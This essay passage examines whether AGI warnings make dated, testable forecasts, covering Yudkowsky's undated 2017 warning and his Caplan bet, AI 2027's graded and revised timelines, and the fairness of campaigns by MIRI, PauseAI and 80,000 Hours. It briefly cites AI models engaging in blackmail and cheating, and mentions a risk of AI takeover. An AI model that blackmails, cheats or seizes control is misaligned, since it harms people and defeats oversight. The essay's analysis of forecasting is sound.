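A prediction about an endpoint usually also implies something about what happens before it. Climate scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 can't say whether it will rain next Tuesday, but they do forecast the climate of 2040. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should appear in the sky beforehand. Another participant in the dispute gave these examples, and thought it reasonable to expect MIRI to make some predictions that follow from its own theory, though not to predict just anything. That seems right. Flight is a partial exception, since Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that it was possible without knowing anything about engines, though he could not have inferred when people would achieve it.

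The reply's main limitation as an argument for urgency is that it doesn't show how soon AGI will come. It may support the claim that AGI will come eventually, or even that it will be dangerous when it does. But saying that the path is unpredictable and only the endpoint is clear gives no reason to start preparing this year instead of in 2050, unless a probability is added.

### When two theories expect the same things

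Kokotajlo offered a different defence. He compared the debate to a cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. People who say the fire will kill the dog predict that the room will get hotter and brighter. If their opponents think the fire will go out, watching the room can show which side is wrong. It can't if their opponents agree that the fire will grow but think the dog will somehow survive, because both sides then expect the same things until the end. It is therefore unfair to call only one side's view unfalsifiable.

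He thinks MIRI has mostly been in the first kind of dispute. For years its opponents said that AGI was not coming and would be harmless if it did. As evidence accumulated, many of them accepted that it was coming but still believed it would be harmless, and then complained that nobody could test the alternative.

Another forum member, Martin Randall, objected that falsifiability is not always symmetrical. Jesus returning tomorrow would refute the theory that he never will, but if he does not return, believers can go on waiting. Kokotajlo replied that a believer must assign some probability to a return tomorrow, so each day without one is slight evidence against the belief. The table applies the same calculation to AGI, and it shows why both men have a point. Years without AGI count against a person who expects it, but only if they expected it at some particular rate, which an undated warning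 does not give.

Kokotajlo is right that if two theories make the same predictions, those predictions can't help us choose between them. People then have to judge the theories by the quality of the arguments and by how plausible each was to begin with. But this defence only works for someone who predicts the same near future as their opponents. Yudkowsky and Soares can't use it while also presenting blackmail and cheating by AI models as what their theory predicts, because a run of well-behaved models should then count against that theory.

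Disputes about timing are easier to test than disputes about motives. A person who expects AGI in two years and one who expects it in forty should disagree about what AI will be able to do next year, how much it will speed up research and how much money it will earn. If they don't, at least one of them has not worked out what their forecast implies.

### A bet on the end of the world

Yudkowsky has put a date on his fears at least once. In January 2017, nine months before the essay, he made a bet with Bryan Caplan, an economist who had never lost a public bet. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan wins if any biological human is still alive on the surface of the Earth then.

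Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan, in which he received $100 and owes $200 in 2030 if the world has not ended, is less of a commitment than it appears. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years. The economist Scott Sumner commented that, apart from the publicity, the bet was simply a loan. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at a real rate of 3%, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and nothing if the world had ended. The bank would have been the better choice however likely he thought doom was, so we can't infer from his acceptance what probability he gave it.

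Caplan's side of the bet isn't strong evidence of his beliefs either. He calls the worry fanciful, but if he could otherwise have earned 2% on his money, the bet would have earned him more on average even with a 35% chance of doom, assuming Yudkowsky pays.

Yudkowsky explained his motives below the announcement. The previous year he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against Donald Trump winning the presidency and the other against AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol. Since Caplan always won his bets and Yudkowsky always lost his, he wanted Caplan to bet that the world would survive. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", but said people might draw conclusions from his feeling that survival until 2030 was "the most I could reasonably ask". His AlphaGo bet is better evidence of how he forecasts. It had a date and real money behind it,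 and he lost because AI progressed faster than he expected.

Caplan has since made a similar bet with one more person, Greg Colburn. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* explains that the optimist pays the pessimist in advance, so that the pessimist can enjoy the money while the world lasts. Colburn accepted $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date as Yudkowsky. Doubling the money in fewer years implies a higher interest rate than Yudkowsky accepted, so Colburn's bet is somewhat better evidence that he means it.

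A bet can also do without a date. One of Caplan's readers said he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000 in 2008 dollars if somebody creates a misaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. In a similar prediction market on Manifold, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders bet on whether Yudkowsky will publicly and unambiguously admit that he was wrong within 24 months of the economy first becoming mostly automated. The market is void if everyone dies in that time. Conditions like these can test a claim about what AGI will do without anyone knowing when it will come, but they can't test whether the warning was urgent, since the economy might become mostly automated in 2028 or in 2090.

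### "Moderately surprised"

MIRI came closer to giving a timeline in a statement it first posted in February 2025. Bensinger and colleagues wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out the arrival of AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised if this outcome were still two decades away".

The remark about a year or two can't be wrong, because something that hasn't been ruled out may still not happen. The remark about two decades is a stronger claim. If "moderately surprised" means that MIRI gave two decades without such an AI a chance of 10% to 20%, the implied constant hazard rate is roughly 8% to 11% a year. At those rates there was a better than 80% chance that nothing would have happened by now, so nearly two years without such an AI is hardly any evidence against the statement. It will be much easier to judge in the 2040s. Even so, it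 goes well beyond the 2017 essay, because two decades without such an AI would count against MIRI and, by its own account, surprise it.

Some of the sceptics were no more precise. Sarah Constantin, who then worked on applications of machine learning, replied to the essay in 2017. She thought AGI was probably further off than Yudkowsky did, but admitted that most of her intuitions came without timelines and that when people pressed her for numbers, she gave contradictory ones. She did feel confident in rejecting the claim that strong AI would arrive in five to ten years and need no concepts beyond those already published.

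The ten years end in October 2027, and her doubt has not been proved wrong so far under any strict definition of AGI. But it was a fairly safe doubt. A reader replied that his own forecast had been spread almost evenly over the next century, with 5% left for later. That gives about a 5% chance in any particular five-year period, so even someone with no idea when AGI would come could have been confident that it would not come in that period. Her condition about new concepts also makes the doubt hard to refute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had appeared in a paper four months earlier, but researchers have added a great deal since, and people could argue for years about which additions were new concepts.

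Constantin also gave a reason to doubt that laboratories were hiding something close to AGI. When she read new papers, she was surprised by how much AI could do about as often as by how little. If secret research had been far ahead of published work, she would have expected a different mix of surprises. This is weak evidence, as she said, but it is more than the essay offered, and anyone who reads the papers can make the same comparison.

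### The price of being specific

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April, is the most ambitious attempt to replace vague warnings with dated ones. It tells the story of the next few years almost month by month, with figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it that way because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague".

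A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contains ten independent details, each 80% likely, there is only an 11% chance that all ten will come true. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, said in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific hypotheses are worth having even when a particular one is unlikely (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

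The title of AI 2027 also misled many readers, who took 2027 to be the date by which its authors expected AGI. They considered it the most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario to say so. By then critics were accusing them of pushing the date back whenever it came near. One post on the Effective Altruism Forum compared this to Elon Musk's annual promise that self-driving Teslas were a year away. Its writer conceded that revising a forecast is not wrong in itself, and that it is hard to say when reasonable revision becomes a repeated mistake.

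One way to tell is to see whether the forecasts ever move the other way, and in 2026 they did.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| February 2026 | AI does all coding | Medians of 2029 (Kokotajlo) and the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | AI does all coding | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
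| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors think it likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at nearly everything | 35–65% before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reported April's change in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The table should be read with some care because its milestones differ. A company with an AI that does all its coding may still need people to decide which experiments to run, while a superhuman AI researcher would make the company's human researchers unnecessary. Ord's list of common mistakes includes using the same words to forecast very different things.

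### Marking their own work

The scenario contained numbers, so its authors could grade it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By July, with more data, that had risen to about 75%. They had expected AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

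The grading was less objective than those figures suggest. Their published graph of how the length of coding tasks would grow contained an error. AI had progressed at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace that their model should have produced. The overall figure also mixes measures of very different importance. They had greatly overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research, which matters more to the story than OpenAI's revenue, and critics focused on that overestimate.

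Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also changed their methods. In August, they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their earlier approach had "huge weaknesses". It extrapolated METR's measurements of task length, but nobody knew what length would correspond to an AI that could take over all coding, or whether any finite length would. They began to rely more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

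Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported a surprise in the other direction. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From those figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They said that the model had been wrong, listed possible reasons without settling on any, and moved their forecasts earlier.

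The group deserves credit for such an admission, which people who give no numbers never have to make. But its model was too fast about 2025 and much too slow about November 2026, so there is not much reason to trust its new forecast about 2027. The revision also relied mainly on one report, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3.

### How critics responded

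The November forecast made definite claims that critics could attack. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the scenario with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does there. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the tasks in the scenario were more than a hundred times as long as those the companies' models could complete, and that the gap was growing. Some gap was to be expected because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, but one that large is a serious problem for the scenario's figures.

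Karthik Tadepalli explained METR's report to his readers and largely endorsed it, but then had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argued that people were updating too quickly. The report is about AI automating AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that outdoes experts in every field, because that step may require data that nobody can collect quickly. He says METR's findings provide no evidence about that step.

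Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, disagreed in part. He considered the report a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, and a moderate reason to expect progress to accelerate afterwards. His disagreement with Tadepalli is narrow enough that evidence could resolve it. If AI takes over most research at some laboratory and progress outside coding and mathematics stays slow, Tadepalli will look right.

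Other people have publicly changed their minds. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI taking over within six to twelve months. Critics can hold both men to these dates. Anthropic had already given a date when it predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to define "powerful AI" before anyone could show the prediction to be false. Redwood thought the prediction was unlikely to come true.

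Dated forecasts also let us compare groups of forecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against eighteen months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer, but they and Todd also expected too little. The people who expected too much were mostly heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take between six and eighteen. This doesn't show who is right about AGI, because eighteen months is a short period and the same people could be wrong about the next step. But we can learn more from these results than from eighteen months of warnings that AGI might come at any time.

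The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be fairly easy to check unless the industry pauses AI development. Lifland and colleagues assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much, and in the same post they call for the whole industry to pause. If the companies did pause, the forecast would no longer apply, and people would probably argue for years about whether the pause had been necessary. Critics could still hold the group to its predictions for the months before the pause, so anyone who gives a warning has good reason to include some predictions that fall due early.

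## Have recruiters and fundraisers used the argument fairly?

Yudkowsky's essay was also an appeal, and MIRI, the institute that published it, depends on donations. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, awarded MIRI $3.75 million in the month the essay appeared. MIRI put the essay at the top of its next newsletter. Further down, it reported a $100,000 grant from the investor Jaan Tallinn and a Berkeley charity, and mentioned a fundraiser planned for December. When the fundraiser began, MIRI (2017) said that raising $850,000 that month would let it double its research team over the next two years. By the last week of December, MIRI (2017) had counted about $2.5 million from 358 donors, including matching funds.

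Nothing shows that the essay brought in this money. The price of Bitcoin peaked that December, and some of MIRI's larger donors held cryptocurrency. In the essay, Yudkowsky also recalls telling students who planned to donate later in life to give about $5 every three months in the meantime, and never to the same organisation twice in a row. A charity that only wanted regular donors would be unlikely to repeat that advice. Yudkowsky was mainly recruiting. He ends with links to research guides, reading lists, a fellowship, workshops and the AI jobs listed by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, but not to a donation page.

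The essay persuaded some readers. One commented that they had been waiting for warning signs, and added, "I think I will not do that anymore." Another said the essay had raised their probability of short timelines "from very low to plausible". Yudkowsky does not argue that AGI is near, but raising the estimate can be reasonable if the reader's low figure came from trusting confident experts and the essay weakened that trust.

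Yudkowsky gave no figure, so readers had to guess what probability "plausible" meant. MIRI could have supplied one, since six months earlier its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) had put a "medium-to-high probability" on AGI not having arrived by 2035 or so, though MIRI's researchers thought an earlier arrival somewhat more likely than they had a year or two before. Readers deciding whether to change careers because of the essay would have wanted to know that.

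### Appeals since 2017

Other organisations have since told people not to wait for a clear sign, and they say quite different things about timing.

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful models. In 2024 it asked for a pause "right now" because of "the small chance that we could be months away". The figure for that chance in PauseAI's *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think* comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the probability of AGI arriving in 2024 at 15%. PauseAI also claims there that weak AGI already exists, although it counts only two of its definition's four criteria as certainly met by GPT-4.

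In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) declined on principle to give a date. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI's American branch, which lobbies and protests for an indefinite pause. She thought people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close, and she wanted them to talk less about timelines and call their representatives. She believed a good plan should not depend on each new forecast. She had seen people abandon promising projects that might not have their full effect until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster project that turned out to be worse.

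A pause would work whether AGI is two years away or ten, as Elmore says, but its value depends on the timing. If AGI is fifty years away, an indefinite pause gives up decades of useful AI to prevent a danger that people might have had time to deal with anyway. A commenter on the post also objected that forecasts had persuaded governments to take AGI seriously, and that they sometimes imply longer timelines than people hear at AI companies and Bay Area parties.

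The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closest to repeating the 2017 essay. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* calls the date a "hard call" that its writers do not claim they can make. They write that it might take ten more years, or a breakthrough might come tomorrow, but "humanity should react soon". They compare themselves to Leo Szilard, who could not have told the American government in 1939 that the first atomic weapon would be ready in six years.

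The comparison leaves out differences in timing and in the size of the requests. Szilard and Einstein said they expected the chain reaction in the immediate future, and they asked for modest things, such as an official contact between the government and the physicists, a supply of uranium and money for experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares give a vaguer date and make a far larger request, an international halt to work on superintelligence.

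Campaigners often give no timeline more specific than "soon". ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* credits "many experts" with the belief that superintelligence could arrive "within just a few years unless we act soon", but doesn't say how likely they think this is. *So where's this AI thing going*, a 2026 introduction by an AI safety researcher, is more informative. It gives a range from two years to a few decades, adds that most forecasting specialists expect AI to become something like an intelligent species within ten years, and presents that forecast as the reason to act now.

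80,000 Hours gives the most detail. In March 2025 it turned nearly all its new effort to AI because it believed AGI by 2030 was "plausible". *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* describes this as a bet that might not pay off. By October 2026, *Will we have AGI by 2030?* gave rough probabilities of 40% for AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% for those effects arriving more slowly but before 2036, and 30% for everything else. The article asks readers to consider changing career to reduce the risks.

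### Is urgency a sales pitch?

In a 2019 blog post, Jessica Taylor, first author of one of the research agendas that Yudkowsky cited in 2017, called short AI timelines a scam. She described an unnamed AI organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within twenty years, and that many of its reasons had to stay secret because publishing them would help somebody build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this "a really good lie" that nobody could disprove.

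Taylor argued that money and fear push forecasts towards earlier dates. A project looks more valuable to its funders if it promises results soon. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union backed it with 1.3 billion euros, and by 2013 many people considered it a failure.

Fear of a rival can raise money too. In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation, a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers. In response, American companies formed a consortium and the Defense Department started a large programme. The Japanese effort fizzled out. According to a *New York Times* report that Taylor quotes, some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues may have exaggerated the threat to get more government support.

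She thought most people involved were fooling themselves rather than consciously lying, and that the field made self-deception easier by dismissing critics who had no better method to offer.

The claim that started her post can be disproved, at least in part. "Probably within twenty years" means a better than even chance by about 2039, which is more definite than anything in Yudkowsky's essay. Her objection applies better to the secret reasons, since outsiders can't check them. As a partial remedy, a commenter suggested that an organisation could publish its full probability distribution and say roughly how much of it comes from reasons it won't share, so that readers could discount that part as they saw fit.

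Others in the discussion disputed more than the secrecy. One said that "scam" was the wrong word for honest reports of biased reasoning, and that someone could write an equally convincing essay about the bias towards *long* timelines. He added that most people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits, so businesses' desire for investment could not explain their views. Another person replied that nonprofits and universities sell expertise, and that "this technology is dangerous and you need guidance" is a good advertisement for it.

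That answer has become more relevant as the field has grown. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into its work on transformative AI since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. The researchers Coefficient Giving supports often live and work with each other and with people at the AI companies, mostly in London and around San Francisco. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith. But a researcher who concluded that AGI was fifty years away might disappoint both a funder and the people closest to them.

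### Who gains from "later"?

People also have reasons to say that AGI is far away. Funding dried up after earlier waves of excitement about AI collapsed, and researchers who remembered this had reason to fear more hype. Several people made this point to Taylor, and one listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks among the prominent researchers who then said AGI was distant. In 2019 a young academic probably risked more by predicting AGI within ten years than by calling it a fantasy.

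Companies can attract investors by promising AGI soon, and can help keep regulators away by saying the dangers are distant. According to Transformer, some companies do both, warning that the technology could be catastrophic and then presenting themselves as the responsible people who must build it first. But a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be had to clear a "much, much lower bar" before publication than claims about its downsides.

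Comfort, as well as money, can sway people's judgments about AGI. When a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, a sceptical reader said there was a chance he would "go fairly crazy" if he earnestly believed the figures. The writer thought this explained the reader's scepticism. The reader replied that he was relying on base rates and what current systems could do, and nobody on the forum could tell whose explanation was right.

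Motives can't settle a question about AI either. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and then hears a campaign group say that action is urgent. If the group would say so 95% of the time when AGI is near and 90% of the time when it isn't, the listener should raise that estimate only to about 21%. The group's motive makes its statement almost worthless as evidence but doesn't make it false, so the listener still has to look at the evidence about AI.

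Six years after Taylor's post, one of the people who had discussed it admitted to having badly underestimated AI's practical and economic effects. The commenter wrote that the boosters of 2019, "whatever their incentives, were straightforwardly directionally correct", but still thought some of them had argued badly and been in a hurry to declare machines equal to people.

In June 2025, three months after reorganising itself around AGI, 80,000 Hours (2025) told its newsletter subscribers that there was "a good chance that AGI won't be here by 2030" and explained why. Recruiting would have been easier without that message, which makes it more informative than a statement that served the organisation's interest.

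### Five tests

Since motives are hard to see and settle little, it makes more sense to judge an appeal by what its makers say and ask for. Five things would separate fair use of the argument from opportunism:

- A probability by a year. Without one, "soon" can mean three years or thirty.
- The same figure for every audience. A group that tells donors 50% and forecasters 10% is choosing its numbers for their effect.
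- Revision in both directions, since honest forecasts sometimes move later.
- A finding, stated beforehand, that would make the matter less urgent.
- A request that fits the uncertainty. Someone who is very unsure of the date should ask for steps that are worth taking over most of the range, or explain why a drastic step is worth its cost anyway.

The table applies four of the tests to six of the appeals. In the sixth, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, Kokotajlo and others proposed in July 2026 that the major powers agree to a slowdown.

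| Appeal | Probability by a year | Revised both ways | Finding that would lower the urgency | Request fits the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay | No | No forecast to revise | An AI winter, in part | Yes |
| PauseAI | Borrowed | No sign of it | None | Doubtful |
| Elmore | No | No forecast to revise | None | Only if the danger is close |
| If Anyone Builds It | No | No forecast to revise | None | Only if the danger is close to certain |
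| 80,000 Hours | Yes | Only towards sooner | Yes | Yes |
| Kokotajlo's slowdown | Yes, in separate forecasts | Yes | Implied by dated predictions | Mostly |

Yudkowsky's essay is fairer than its lack of numbers suggests, because he asked readers for only a couple of hours of thought every six months. That is worth doing at almost any probability a worried reader might hold. He also conceded that another AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress, would show that AGI would take longer, though nobody would know how much longer.

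The book's website asks for much more, with equally vague timing. It also uses other people's forecasts selectively. It reports that the estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 in two years, and that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, which AI went on to do. These are real forecasting failures, and they show that experts have been too slow to expect progress. But the page mentions no forecasts that expected progress too soon. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a halt is worth almost any sacrifice if superintelligence is nearly certain to kill everyone. Their request therefore depends much more on how dangerous they think AI is than on its timing.

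Outsiders can't easily check whether a group gives everyone the same figure, because they don't hear what it tells donors in private. There is no public evidence that MIRI told donors one thing and forecasters another. But it has twice left a rough estimate out of the text most people would read. In 2017 it included its researchers' view of 2035 in a strategy update but not in the essay. In 2025 it wrote that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, but on the book's website, written for a far larger public, it said only that nobody knows. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* argues that matching levels of computing power to human-level intelligence is almost pure speculation. This is a reason to distrust precise dates, but not to leave out a rough figure MIRI has already published.

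80,000 Hours passes most of the tests, with some reservations. It is honest that its probabilities can "easily move around by 25 percentage points depending on the day", but this means the 40% could be 15% or 65%, and a person might sensibly choose a different career at each. The revisions it describes have also all been in the same direction. In August 2025 it expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and AI had nearly solved the benchmark by September.

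The charity eventually said what would make AGI less urgent. When it changed strategy in March 2025, it promised to identify signs that it was on the wrong course, but named none. A reader with the username untanglerfish asked it to commit to some, for example by promising to return to its broader work if AI investment fell below some level or models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. The October 2026 article partly meets this request. It argues that computing power and the number of researchers can't keep growing at their present rate much beyond 2030, because of limits on chip factories, electricity and talent. On this argument, if AI that can contribute to AI research has not arrived by 2028–2032, the chance of its arriving in any later year falls substantially.

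On that view, the urgency has an end date, which an undated warning lacks. But this is a forecast, not a promise that the charity will change course.

80,000 Hours also adapts its request to the person. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd told Qureshi, who hosts its podcast, that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a new graduate and a senior official have very different influence today. Elmore and PauseAI, by contrast, ask the same thing of everyone.

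Kokotajlo has been the most open about his numbers, through the AI Futures Project's dated forecasts, which have moved later as well as earlier. His proposal is also less drastic than an indefinite pause. He and his co-authors want companies in several countries to scale up "slowly and safely" and to be transparent about everything except the model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), so that outsiders can check on them. They doubted that their audience would listen, but Kokotajlo, quoted in Axios, thinks it is still good to recommend "what would actually be good".

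### "10% by year X"

The forum writer who upset the sceptical reader also made a more general proposal. Campaigners and forecasters usually quote the median date for AGI, but he thought that with the whole world at stake, they should treat the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving as the deadline for preventing a catastrophe. He took that year to be 2026, based on a site that combines several forecasts, and concluded that a global treaty was already overdue. He adapted the story of the alien ship to match, writing that if astronomers gave aliens a 10% chance of landing this year, humanity would be doing a lot more than it is now.

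His version improves on the one in the 2017 essay, where everybody knows when the ship will land. The 10% date also gives people who have to prepare for AGI information they need and can't get from the median. Toby Ord gives even odds of transformative AI by 2038, but his 80% range begins only three years out. If he splits the remaining 20% evenly between earlier and later dates, his 10% date is about 2029.

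One weakness of the proposal is that early dates depend heavily on what counts as AGI. A question behind the combined forecast used the same four criteria as PauseAI, which were Winograd schemas, a college entrance exam, a Turing test and an old video game called *Montezuma's Revenge*. A critic pointed out that a company could train a single model to do those four things without making it dangerous or even very general. The writer replied that the rules required one unified system and that any such system could do much else, but the two did not agree. Another reader put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at well below one in 10,000, which would put the 10% date beyond most people's lifetimes.

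The choice of 10% is also arbitrary. A 1% chance might justify a few research grants, while a worldwide ban, which costs far more, would need a higher figure. A campaigner who can choose the threshold can get almost any year they like. PauseAI goes furthest, warning of a "small chance that we could be months away" without naming a threshold.

Even correct forecasts would often look like misses to the public. If a group announces every January a 10% chance of AGI that year, and is right about the odds each time, there is still a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that five years pass without AGI. Many people hear a probability as a deadline, and they would conclude that the group had been wrong five times.

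Quoting both dates would avoid most of this. "A 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2038" is only a few words longer, and it gives people a reason to prepare early without leading them to expect AGI in 2029.

### Crying wolf

In early 2025 another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who was worried about AI, looked for false alarms. Critics kept saying that safety advocates had predicted disasters that never came, but none of them cited an example. The writer asked on Twitter for a specific prediction that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of them were probably sympathetic, so this is weak evidence that no such predictions exist.

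People who replied did find proposals for regulation that looked excessive in hindsight. In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society had suggested strict rules for a class of models that it thought could threaten humanity's existence. The threshold for that class was a level of computing power that Meta had already exceeded with a model anyone could download. As the writer insisted, asking for a precaution is different from predicting a disaster, but the public does not always notice the difference.

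Critics have called warnings false alarms even when the warnings contained no date. Examples are the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the one-sentence statement on extinction and Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. When somebody says that a danger is urgent, listeners supply their own deadline. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in five to twenty years, and within months people were calling him an alarmist because nothing had happened. He could point out that his range runs until 2043, but a campaigner who had only said "soon" would have no date to point to.

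Undated warnings seem to delay the loss of trust, but they probably make trust harder to repair. A forecaster who gives dates can publish a score, admit an error and be more careful next time, as the AI Futures Project has done. People who warned without dates have nothing to score. When the public loses patience with them, it is also likely to lose patience with others who sound similar, including people whose forecasts were good.

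Repeated warnings about extinction had not made the public stop listening by the autumn of 2026. After more than three years of such warnings without a catastrophe, Jacob Coxon's resignation alarmed more people than any earlier warning. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face had made the old warnings look less like false alarms. If AI progress slowed for five years, people might take the same warnings much less seriously.

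Some campaigners accept that risk. One replied to the forum post that it is very hard to get urgent political action if campaigners hedge every statement. He put the chance of doom from AGI at about 90%, and said he would accept being accused of crying wolf if humanity survived. But he could tell the public his 90% estimate and also say when he expects AGI.

The post recommended stressing uncertainty and making fewer specific forecasts, which would make advocates harder to catch in an error but also harder to check. Even so, the post says that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged within ten years at the most, it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf. Critics can hold the post to that deadline, which falls around the beginning of 2035.
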